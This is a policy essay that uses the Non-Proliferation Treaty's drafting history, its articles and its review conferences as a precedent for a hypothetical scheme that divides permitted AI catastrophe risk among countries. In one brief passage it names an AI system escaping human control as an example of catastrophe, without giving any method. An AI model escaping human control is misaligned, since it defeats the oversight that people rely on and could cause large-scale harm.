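# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states as a precedent for giving today's AI powers a larger share of permitted risk

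## The question: what the NPT gave five states, and what an AI risk allowance would give today's leaders

### The treaty and its two classes of member

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into five states with nuclear weapons and a large majority that promise never to acquire them. Governments first signed it on 1 July 1968, and it has been in force since 1970. Nearly every country in the world is a member, 191 in all according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

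The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition in *Text of the Treaty*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), doesn't name any countries. Five had tested a device by then: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949, later succeeded by Russia), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other member of the treaty is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of its technical ability.

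Diplomats and scholars usually describe the treaty as a grand bargain with three parts. First, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree never to build or accept nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they don't divert nuclear material to bombs. The five nuclear-weapon states agree not to hand weapons over or help anyone else make them. Second, the five promise in return to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline. Third, all members keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the technically advanced ones agree to help the others develop it. Karim Haggag, who directs the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives a shorter version in the institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). He leaves out civilian energy and says that other states will not develop nuclear forces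 if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament.

The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to join the treaty to get their status. Carl Robichaud recounts in the magazine *Asterisk* that France and China stayed out until 1992. The treaty also sets no limit on how many weapons the five may hold, and Robichaud puts the American and Soviet arsenals at 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. SIPRI estimates the world total in January 2026 at about 12,187 warheads, with Russia and the United States holding around 83% of the usable ones.

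Four other states have nuclear weapons and are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's 1967 cutoff, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Members originally agreed to keep the treaty for 25 years and then decide on its future. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which kept the 1967 cutoff in place.

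### An allowance for AI risk

AI risk allowances, which do not exist today, would make a similar division of permitted risk. A body of states would decide how large a probability of AI-caused global catastrophe to tolerate in a given period, then divide that total among countries. A state's allowance would be the share of the total that its developers may create between them. Such catastrophes include an engineered pandemic that AI helped someone to make, or an AI system that escapes human control and does enormous damage.

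It helps to have numbers to argue about, so here is an invented example. The total is 1 in 10,000 a year. The United States gets 40% of it, China gets 40%, and everyone else shares the remaining 20%. American developers may then create a 1 in 25,000 chance of catastrophe each year, Chinese developers the same, and the developers of all other countries together 1 in 50,000. If the other 191 members of the United Nations split their portion evenly, each would have about 1 in 9.5 million, roughly 1/380 of the American share. (Probabilities this small very nearly add up, as long as one country's conduct does not raise the danger from another's. In a race it might.)

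Incumbents are the states that lead when negotiators set the rule and that receive the larger rights under it. In this example, they are the United States and China. A latecomer is a state that could reach the leaders' capability afterwards.

A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is high by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Those figures concern the death of a member of the public from a power station, whereas the example applies the higher figure to a global catastrophe.

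The same number looks severe, though, compared with what many experts believe about AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones notes that many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large as the mortality risk the United States faced in the Covid-19 pandemic, which was roughly 0.3%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 0.1% over a decade. If those experts are right, the world's risk would be at least three times the limit when the agreement began, and the incumbents would have to make deep cuts even with 80% of the allowance. Their share would still be a privilege, since everyone else would have to fit into much less.

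Engineers already use the phrase "risk budget" for something less contentious. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking an AI system's risk over time, sets the permitted total as the sum of three maximums, one each for the system's data, hardware and models. A system passes if its estimated risk is at or below that sum. The arithmetic is the same as in the 40/40/20 split, but the politics are absent because one organisation is responsible for all the parts and there are no separate parties that could withdraw from an agreement.

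### What a real rule would count

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure this risk nearly as precisely as the example requires. A LessWrong discussion of a related scheme, *Risk contracts: a crackpot idea to save the world*, explains the problem by comparison with carbon dioxide, which suits a budget because emissions are easy to measure and their effects are roughly proportional to their amount. Neither is true of the probability that some action will end the world. Even if the risk could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide how large the budget should be.

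Attempts to put numbers on AI risk support this objection. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to convert the danger levels published by AI companies into common numerical limits. For misuse, they multiply the expected number of attacks of a given kind in a year by the chance that one succeeds and the harm from a success. The extra harm due to AI is the difference between that product with AI and without it. They produced a worked calculation for cyberattacks, though they present many of its inputs as illustrative guesses. They estimate that cybercrime already does $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold range even though cybercrime happens every day. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too weak to support a numerical limit. The risk of a catastrophe that has never happened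 is unlikely to be easier to estimate, and if regulators cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 25,000 from one of 1 in 2,500, they cannot tell whether a state is complying with its allowance or exceeding it tenfold.

Companies do not have such numbers for themselves either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance because its policy does not state the maximum risk the developer will accept.

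So a real rule would probably cap a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare possible measures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal in principle but are, in their judgement, still highly unreliable. They also warn that a limit on estimated risk rewards whoever produces artificially low estimates. The temptation to do so would surely grow if national shares depended on the estimates. They advise companies to decide how much risk is too much, use that decision to help set capability limits, and then rely mainly on those limits. Under a rule like this, the 1 in 10,000 figure would still be the reason for the rule, but inspectors would check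 models' capabilities.

Recent proposals would limit stand-ins for risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want Washington and Beijing to head a group of countries that caps how much computing power developers may use to train a model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. Laboratories would adopt common limits, set partly in terms of loss, with no larger share for any country. They would cross each limit only after they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities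 for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A laboratory could therefore stay within the loss limit and go on making its models more capable.

The choice of stand-in for risk also changes what an unequal share would mean. Negotiators could split a world total of computing power 40/40/20, much as they would split a probability. They couldn't divide capability this way, because nobody can hold 40% of the ability to design a virus. An unequal capability rule would need a higher ceiling for the incumbents than for everyone else. That would look much more like the NPT, because some states would be allowed a capability that others were denied.

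### How far the parallel goes

Both arrangements fix rights according to which countries were ahead on a chosen date. The NPT recognized as nuclear-weapon states those that had exploded a bomb before 1 January 1967. An AI allowance would favor the countries that had the strongest developers when negotiators settled the shares. A country whose laboratories caught up five years later would still be confined to the 20%.

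In other respects the 40/40/20 split is better for the states at the bottom than the NPT is. It gives them a small share of the permitted risk, whereas the NPT allows non-nuclear-weapon states no nuclear weapons at all. It also sets a numerical limit for the incumbents, which the NPT never did for the five. But the NPT commits the five to negotiate towards giving up their weapons, and a bare 40/40/20 rule includes no commitment to move towards equal shares. AI is also a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, as Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, so a small allowance might harm a country far more than going without nuclear weapons does.

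### Lasting, being accepted and working

People who cite the NPT as a success or a failure often conflate whether the privileged tier lasts, whether the states outside it accept it as rightful, and whether the arrangement achieves its purpose. The answers seem to differ for the NPT.

The same five states have held nuclear-weapon status under the NPT for more than half a century, but that does not guarantee the arrangement will last another decade. In November 2026, Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said parliament would move quickly to legislate withdrawal from the treaty once the country's leaders decided on it, according to a Fars report cited by the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). No leader had yet made that decision.

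Acceptance of the treaty is weaker. In May 2026 the members' review conference, which normally meets every five years to assess the treaty, ended without an agreed outcome for the third time running. Afterwards Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, reminded reporters that the legal obligations remain, and told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side without disarmament in return. Both remarks can be true, because a state may obey a rule it thinks unjust if leaving would do it more harm. A government assessing whether an AI allowance would hold therefore needs to know whether other states would obey because they thought it fair or only because leaving would be worse.

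The usual evidence that the treaty has served its purpose compares a 1963 forecast with today's count. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, and today nine have nuclear weapons. The low number is impressive, but it does not show how much the treaty contributed. Robichaud likens the early NPT to a white picket fence, and gives much of the credit to American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, sanctions, the threat of force, and a norm that gradually developed against acquiring the weapons.

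With AI, there is not even a count to rely on. Outsiders can usually see whether a country has tested a bomb, but not whether the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the true figure were 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, the world would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years unharmed, and the rule could appear to have worked when it had failed from the start. Conversely, an allowance might hold for a decade, keep the risk down during the most dangerous period, and then collapse. Whether that counts as failure depends on which of the three questions is being asked.

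Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they may not agree. Treaty documents record what governments promised, and conference and court records show what they later complained about, but a state can protest for fifty years without thinking of leaving. Case histories better explain why particular governments built weapons or gave them up, but there are few of them, and each government faced different enemies. Statistical studies cover many more states, but countries that didn't want a bomb had the least reason not to sign, which makes it hard to isolate the treaty's effect. Survey experiments measure what people think of a rule, which may differ from how their governments act. Moral arguments bear on whether latecomers ought to accept a smaller share, but not on whether the arrangement will last, since a treaty can be both unjust and durable. The evidence on AI itself consists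 of scholars' comparisons with nuclear technology, the conduct of governments and companies in 2026, and formal models. The conduct is recent and may not last, and the models' results depend on what their builders assume a state would gain by staying out.

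## The treaty text and its drafting record

No article of the NPT says that five states may keep nuclear weapons. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a law article, reproduces testimony in which Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told the Senate that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted". The five keep their weapons because the ban on making them applies only to other states. Less conspicuous clauses on inspection, amendment and the cut-off date protect this difference in treatment.

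### The articles in turn

In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them, and in Article II the other members promise to go without. In *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, written while he was chairman of the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goldschmidt calls the Article I promise the unwritten law of the nuclear club and sees no genuine concession in it. Under an AI risk allowance, the incumbents would promise not to pass on their most dangerous models. This would rule out releasing one as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Latecomers would promise not to build or acquire models that took them over their share.

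Article III requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their civilian programmes. No member may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even one outside the treaty, unless the material comes under IAEA inspection. An AI agreement could similarly make sales of advanced chips conditional on inspections of data centres. But under the 40/40/20 split, inspectors would have to visit the incumbents too, because they would also have limits.

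Article IV, on civilian nuclear energy, commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Goldschmidt reads the treaty as forbidding nuclear explosions and allowing everything else, including the steps that produce bomb material. In March 1970, as the treaty came into force, West Germany was joining Britain and the Netherlands in a uranium enrichment project. The AI equivalent would be a right to build and use any system below the limit, with technical help from the leaders, so a latecomer could lawfully come quite close to the forbidden capability.

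Article V covers the now-abandoned idea of using nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. Non-nuclear-weapon states may not make nuclear explosives even for this purpose, so the article promises them explosions as a service, at a price that excludes research costs. No state ever officially requested one, according to *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat who took part in some of the talks. An AI power might similarly offer to run a restricted AI system for other countries, for instance to design a vaccine.

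In Article VI, all members, with or without nuclear weapons, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament, though the usual account of the grand bargain treats this as a duty of the five. An AI counterpart would commit all parties to negotiate towards smaller or more equal shares of permitted risk. Article VII, which is much less contentious, lets groups of states ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. Similarly, a group of countries might agree to leave their AI allowances unused.

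Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to amend. A majority of all members must approve a change, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member then on the IAEA's board. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The cut-off date is subject to the same rule, so a state seeking to become the sixth nuclear-weapon state would need the consent of all five. In an AI allowance, this rule would let the United States or China block any change in the shares. The ratification rule would not carry over, since a larger share for one country means a smaller one for another. Article VIII also provides for a conference, five years after the treaty takes effect, to review how it is working.

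Article IX sets the 1967 cutoff for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, and an AI agreement would need its own criterion and date for deciding who is an incumbent. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member makes that judgment itself, but must explain it to the other members and the United Nations Security Council. Three months might be long enough for a country leaving an AI agreement to train a model well over its old limit. Article X also required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue, and negotiators of an AI allowance could schedule a vote on the shares in the same way.

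### How the two superpowers agreed on a draft

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament negotiated the treaty in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairs. France refused its seat and China had none. In a history of the negotiation, Shaker (2016) dates the first American draft to 17 August 1965 and the first Soviet draft to 24 September.

For a year the two governments argued mainly about West Germany. The Americans had proposed a nuclear force owned jointly by NATO members, and their draft allowed it as long as a nuclear power could veto firing the weapons. The Soviet draft ruled it out. In a confidential note of April 1968, *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs judged that the main Soviet aim throughout was to make Germany renounce the bomb for good. In late 1966 the United States gave up the joint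 force, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to American weapons on allied soil and to NATO consultations about their use. Articles I and II come from that deal, and the two governments never let anyone else change them.

The other states had meanwhile set out terms of their own. Eight non-aligned members of the committee (Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, as Egypt then called itself) wrote a joint memorandum in September 1965. In November the UN General Assembly (1965) adopted Resolution 2028, which lists five principles for the treaty:

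- It should have no loopholes through which nuclear or non-nuclear powers could spread the weapons.
- It should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between the two groups.
- It should be a step towards disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
- It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should leave states free to create regional zones without nuclear weapons.

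The resolution passed by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. Agreement was easy because nobody had to define an acceptable balance. India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, thought it meant that both groups must stop making weapons. Brazil's delegate would have settled for less. *Telegram from Ambassador Trivedi, 'Non-Aligned Meeting'* (Trivedi, 1967) reports that he conceded, at a private meeting of the eight non-aligned states in June 1967, that they could not hope for an exact balance. He thought the question was whether they would sign a treaty that placed no obligations at all on the nuclear powers. The obligations he considered necessary included a halt to the arms race, security guarantees and a promise about peaceful nuclear energy.

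Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, openly defended unequal duties. Its delegate, Winkler, argued in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting* (1967) that nuclear weapons could spread in two ways, by states that had them giving them away or by other states building them, so each group had to promise something different. He added that non-nuclear states had themselves proposed this at the United Nations in 1961, and that tying the treaty to disarmament would only delay it. His case was reasonable, and defenders of an AI treaty would probably make a similar one.

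Trivedi answered that Winkler had started the story too late. Proposals since 1946 had aimed both to stop the spread of the weapons and to restrain the states that already had them. In the 1950s British and French delegates had themselves warned that others would build bombs unless the existing powers stopped, as France and China had since done. At another meeting, Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that nobody wanted compensation for forgoing the weapons. He wanted the rule to apply to everybody. His forecast has been less accurate than his history, because the five went on building after 1968 and only four more states, including India, have nuclear weapons today.

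### The draft of August 1967 and what changed

On 24 August 1967 the two chairs presented identical drafts. The article on inspections was blank, there was no article on disarmament, and the treaty was to last forever. The US Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which American embassies gave other governments to explain the draft, argues that unlimited duration would inspire confidence. It also points out that the preamble declares an intention to end the arms race, wording it traces to the eight non-aligned states.

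Criticising the draft on 28 September, Trivedi denied that there can be a balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). The platitude was the preamble and the prohibition was Article II, which he thought gave the nuclear powers a licence to go on producing. He hoped it was an oversight that Article I did not stop one nuclear power from helping another to make weapons, but the gap remains in the treaty. He argued that inspections should cover all states or none, and that if any states deserved suspicion, it was those with nuclear weapons. He also objected to a "double veto" on amendments.

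The text changed a good deal over the next nine months, though mostly in places that did not touch the arsenals.

| Subject | Draft of 24 August 1967 | Treaty as signed on 1 July 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections (III) | Blank | Inspections of non-nuclear-weapon states, which may make their agreements with the IAEA singly or in groups | West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands |
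| Peaceful nuclear energy (IV) | A right to use it and to exchange information | Adds a duty to facilitate exchanges of equipment and materials, and to help developing countries | Mexico, with Brazil, Nigeria, Romania and others |
| Peaceful explosions (V) | A declaration in the preamble | A binding article | Mexico |
| Disarmament (VI) | Declarations in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden and others |
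| Amendments (VIII) | Bind all members once enough have ratified | Bind only those that ratify | Romania |
| Reviews (VIII) | One conference after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks, with the preamble's aims in their scope | Sweden, Britain |
| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a majority decision | Italy, West Germany, Switzerland |

In support of Article IV, Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries renouncing certain experiments for ever should receive the scientific benefits of those experiments, and that the nuclear powers should have a legal duty to provide them. Timerbaev reports that the United States and the Soviet Union disliked the idea and gave way in stages, with the last changes coming only in the General Assembly in the spring of 1968. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the "ransom" for non-nuclear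 states' signatures was getting rather out of hand. But the concessions had limits. Italy proposed that the nuclear powers regularly give the other members a quantity of fissile material, and the proposal failed.

Article VI also began as a Mexican proposal. In September 1967 Mexico suggested that each nuclear-weapon state should undertake to negotiate, "with all speed", agreements to destroy all existing stocks. The superpowers kept the duty to negotiate but removed the list of subjects for negotiation. They also extended the duty to every member, so the clause no longer applied only to the nuclear-weapon states. Sweden then obtained two small additions, the phrase "at an early date" for the end of the arms race and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament".

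Industrial countries cared more about inspections. West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that foreign inspectors would take commercial secrets, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not be inspected. An AI developer would have the same fear about inspectors with access to its models. West Germany and Italy also argued that Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, already inspected them without letting in anyone from the Eastern bloc. The Soviet Union rejected this argument because, as Goldschmidt explains, it thought Euratom inspection came close to letting the Germans inspect themselves. In the compromise of January 1968, Euratom kept its system and the IAEA gained the right to verify it. West Germany's military objections to the treaty had almost no effect, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but its commercial objections got results.

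To ease the complaint about unequal inspections, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union refused to do so. Goldschmidt compares a country making such an offer to a traveller who may choose which suitcases customs officers open. The offers meant that American and British firms would in principle run the same risk of espionage as German ones. But the IAEA could afford to inspect only a handful of the plants, and nothing it found there could have restricted the American or British arsenals.

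The argument about duration bears most directly on AI. Switzerland, which was not on the committee, sent a memorandum saying that it was hard to accept a permanent treaty in a field where developments were so unpredictable. West Germany proposed renewal every five years. Italy wanted a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state except those that gave notice. The final clause set a term of 25 years but, unlike Italy's proposal, let a majority decide for every state what happened next. The majority could extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods, but could not let it lapse. The Swiss objection is stronger for AI, where the ranking of countries and companies can change within a year or two and a first term of 25 years would be far too long.

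### What the others failed to get

Romania wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete steps within five years to reduce their weapons and eventually eliminate them. The Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March 1968, saying it would wreck co-operation on the treaty. India and Sweden wanted the treaty's continuation to depend on progress in disarmament, and the superpowers rejected that too. They argued that combining the two subjects would make the negotiations fail, while a treaty against the spread of weapons would make later disarmament easier. As late as 31 May, a Soviet diplomat asked the Americans whether Article VI could mention the elimination of stockpiles. The Americans objected, and the Soviet side dropped the matter to avoid delaying the treaty.

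Supporters added a line to the General Assembly's resolution on the treaty, calling for it to be followed "as soon as possible" by effective measures on nuclear disarmament, according to the UN General Assembly record of the change. The line is not binding because it is in the preamble of a resolution that recommends the treaty.

Non-nuclear states also failed to get security guarantees in the treaty. They wanted a binding promise that nobody would attack or threaten them with the weapons they were renouncing. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed an article forbidding nuclear attacks on members that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, so the article would not have protected it, and the Americans refused. The superpowers instead addressed the matter in a separate Security Council resolution, with declarations that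 they would help a victim. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs thought the text added nothing to what the United Nations Charter already required. A latecomer in an AI agreement might want similar protection against cyberattack or coercion by an incumbent with much stronger systems, and the NPT suggests it would have trouble getting this into the treaty itself.

The successful demands required the nuclear powers to share technology, attend conferences or negotiate, all of which they could do without giving up any warheads. Any demand that would have put a number, a date or a condition on their arsenals failed. The ability to build a bomb does not by itself explain who won concessions. West Germany and Italy had that ability, but Mexico, which had already signed a treaty making Latin America a nuclear-free zone, got more into the text than either. It seems to have mattered more that Mexico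 asked for things the superpowers could grant without limiting their arsenals.

If an AI negotiation went the same way, latecomers could expect access to models, technical help and regular reviews, but no date for equal shares. But the NPT is only one case, and the bargaining positions may differ. The NPT's superpowers wanted other states to sign and did not have to accept any numerical limit in return. An AI allowance that limited the incumbents would already have conceded the principle the nuclear powers defended hardest.

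### Why the line fell on 1 January 1967

The cut-off date of 1 January 1967 first appeared in the draft of August 1967, nearly eight months later. The State Department's official reason for choosing it was that, in late 1966, the General Assembly had appealed to all states to do nothing that would help spread nuclear weapons or hamper a treaty. According to Timerbaev, the practical reason for having a date was that, without one, a state that built a bomb after the treaty took effect could claim the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state.

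China had exploded its first device on 16 October 1964, more than two years before the cutoff, so it qualified despite its complete opposition to the treaty. India had not tested a device. Any cutoff between the Chinese test and the signing of the treaty would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. A cutoff before October 1964 would have excluded China, which could then have joined only by giving up its bomb. A cutoff some way in the future might have let India in, but it would also have encouraged every capable government to test before the deadline. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem and would have a strong reason to choose a date that had already passed.

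The rule also rewarded states for having built nuclear weapons. Trivedi had anticipated this in July 1967, a month before the draft appeared. He imagined someone telling a country whose aggressive neighbour had built nuclear weapons, "You were more advanced than they were, but you have been good", and asking it to let the neighbour carry on. No people would ever accept that, he said. A country that held back from training dangerous AI models would have the same grievance if the reference date favoured countries that had trained them.

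The treaty's criterion for nuclear-weapon states was at least easy to apply. An explosion is a single event with a date, and each of the five had shown it had the bomb by setting one off. AI has no obvious equivalent. Negotiators could use the largest training run before a certain day, or scores in a test of dangerous capabilities, but each measure would produce a different list of countries, so countries would disagree about which to use.

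### What the negotiators said and why they said it

India publicly objected to the treaty on grounds of equality. In March 1967 the government told the Parliament of India (1967) that the treaty should not be "a discriminatory or an unequal treaty", and Trivedi made the same case in Geneva throughout the year. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study by an Indian defence institute, quotes an April 1968 note by M. A. Husain, a senior Indian diplomat, which shows that the government had already decided not to sign. Husain doubted some of India's own arguments. He thought disarmament measures would be hard to justify in a treaty about the spread of weapons, and he considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable. Yet he advised his colleagues to keep complaining about the nuclear powers' growing arsenals, in order to "justify our decision not to sign NPT".

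A committee of senior officials then instructed India's delegation to vote for any improvement in the disarmament clauses but say that it did not go far enough. Husain also advised against making too much of the Chinese threat, partly because the nuclear powers might respond with more security assurances, which India had been requesting in public. This means that no redrafting of Article VI was likely to bring India into the treaty, and nobody could have learned that from the speeches in Geneva. It doesn't mean that Trivedi was insincere or that the treaty was fair.

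The same doubt applies to West Germany, Italy and Japan. Timerbaev's history reports a suspicion that their commercial complaints partly hid a reluctance to forgo nuclear weapons, since a government could respectably voice concern for its industry but could not admit that reluctance. France denounced a treaty that would "legalize discrimination between States" but promised in the same year to behave exactly as if it had signed.

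Support for the treaty is also hard to interpret. The General Assembly endorsed it on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Two months earlier, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs had observed that most non-nuclear states could not have built a bomb anyway and stood to gain if their neighbours promised not to. Their votes may therefore be poor evidence of whether they found the terms fair. The drafting record is good evidence of what incumbents will and won't concede when they write a rule. It can show that West Germany pressed for a limited term and got one of 25 years, but not why Germany was still a member when that term ended.

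## Review conferences, court rulings and the disarmament promise

Article VI has no deadline and no measure of progress, so NPT members can argue indefinitely about whether the five nuclear-weapon states have honoured it. They have argued about this since 1970, mostly at the review conferences. Delegations there decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a joint verdict.

### The early reviews

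Members have held eleven review conferences and reached some kind of agreement at five, in 1975, 1985, 1995, 2000 and 2010. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a history from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the dissent in the early agreements. In 1975 the conference president wrote most of the final declaration, and delegations accepted it only after attaching their own reservations. In 1985 the final document recorded a disagreement over the lack of a treaty banning nuclear tests, and one scholar called the result a "bogus consensus". The 1980 and 1990 conferences failed, largely over the same issue.

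A review conference can agree on a document even when the five are not disarming. In 1985 the world's arsenals were close to their largest ever size, and Israel had recently destroyed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless worked together for a consensus, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). By 2015 there were far fewer warheads, but that year's conference failed. Relations between the great powers and events in the Middle East seem to explain the outcomes better than the number of weapons does.

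### What the extension of 1995 cost

The treaty's first term ended in 1995, and the five nuclear-weapon states wanted to make it permanent. They probably had the votes, since Article X let a majority decide and Canada had gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for an indefinite extension, over half the membership. But a permanent treaty forced on dozens of unwilling members would have started with little authority, so the five wanted a decision without a vote, which gave the other members something to bargain with.

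Members extended the treaty indefinitely as part of a package that also included principles for disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution on making the Middle East a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The principles included finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996 and promptly negotiating an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. The Middle East resolution mattered most to Arab states, because Israel had nuclear weapons and was outside the NPT.

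The five got their part of the deal immediately, while the other members are still waiting for most of theirs. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it is not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Paul Meyer, a Canadian professor of international studies, points out in a 2026 essay that governments have not spent a single day negotiating the treaty on fissile material (Meyer, *Requiem for a Treaty*). They have not established a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East either.

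Article X also allowed the treaty to be extended for a series of fixed terms. If members had chosen that, the non-nuclear-weapon states could have asked at every renewal for something new or for delivery of what they were owed. Latecomers in an AI agreement would have the same reason to prefer shares that expire every few years, although the incumbents could also use each renewal to ask for more.

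### The commitments of 2000 and 2010

The 2000 conference is the only one at which members agreed on both a review of the past five years and a plan for the next five. They adopted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals and the principle that cuts should be irreversible. According to UNIDIR, the wording was ambiguous enough for every side to claim victory, and the prospects for carrying out the steps already looked bleak. At the next conference, in 2005, several nuclear-weapon states disowned the steps, and the conference failed.

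In 2010 members agreed on a 64-point action plan that reaffirmed the thirteen steps and endorsed a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone. They could not agree on a review of the previous five years, which the president issued as personal reflections. The 2012 conference did not take place, and no review conference since 2010 has reached a substantive agreement.

Neither document amended the treaty, so a promise made at a review conference is easier for the next government to drop than one in the treaty itself. The 1968 treaty left the details of disarmament for later, and they ended up in texts that any of the five could abandon without leaving the NPT.

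### Three failures in a row

In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement because the draft referred to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. It is less clear who blocked agreement at the 2026 conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May.

The president of the 2026 review conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave time for negotiation. That draft was 13 pages long and the last was eight, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), a report from the conference by two staff members of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Much of the deleted text concerned the five nuclear-weapon states' own weapons.

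| Subject | Earlier wording | Last draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament talks | A call on the five to begin negotiations | "Constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
| Humanitarian harm | The consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons | The consequences of "nuclear war" |
| Promises not to attack non-nuclear-weapon states | Those states have a "right" to binding promises | They have an "interest" in them |
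| No first use (using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack) | A call to adopt it | Deleted |
| The 1995 extension | Indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession | Deleted |
| Reports by the five on their disarmament | Open to discussion in full sessions in every review cycle | A private session in the next cycle only |

One seemingly small change was to express concern about "nuclear war". Sethi and Samudra (2026) point out in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that this wording leaves out a single nuclear strike, and so implies that some uses might be tolerable. Mexico's delegation replied that the evidence of humanitarian catastrophe comes from two bombs and thousands of tests, none of which was a nuclear war. The five also refused to reaffirm the undertaking of 2000 in full. The last draft only recalled it, with the qualification "in accordance with Article VI".

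The draft kept a reference to Article VI, a mention of the ban treaty, and the principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Most members also defeated an American attempt to remove support for the test-ban treaty.

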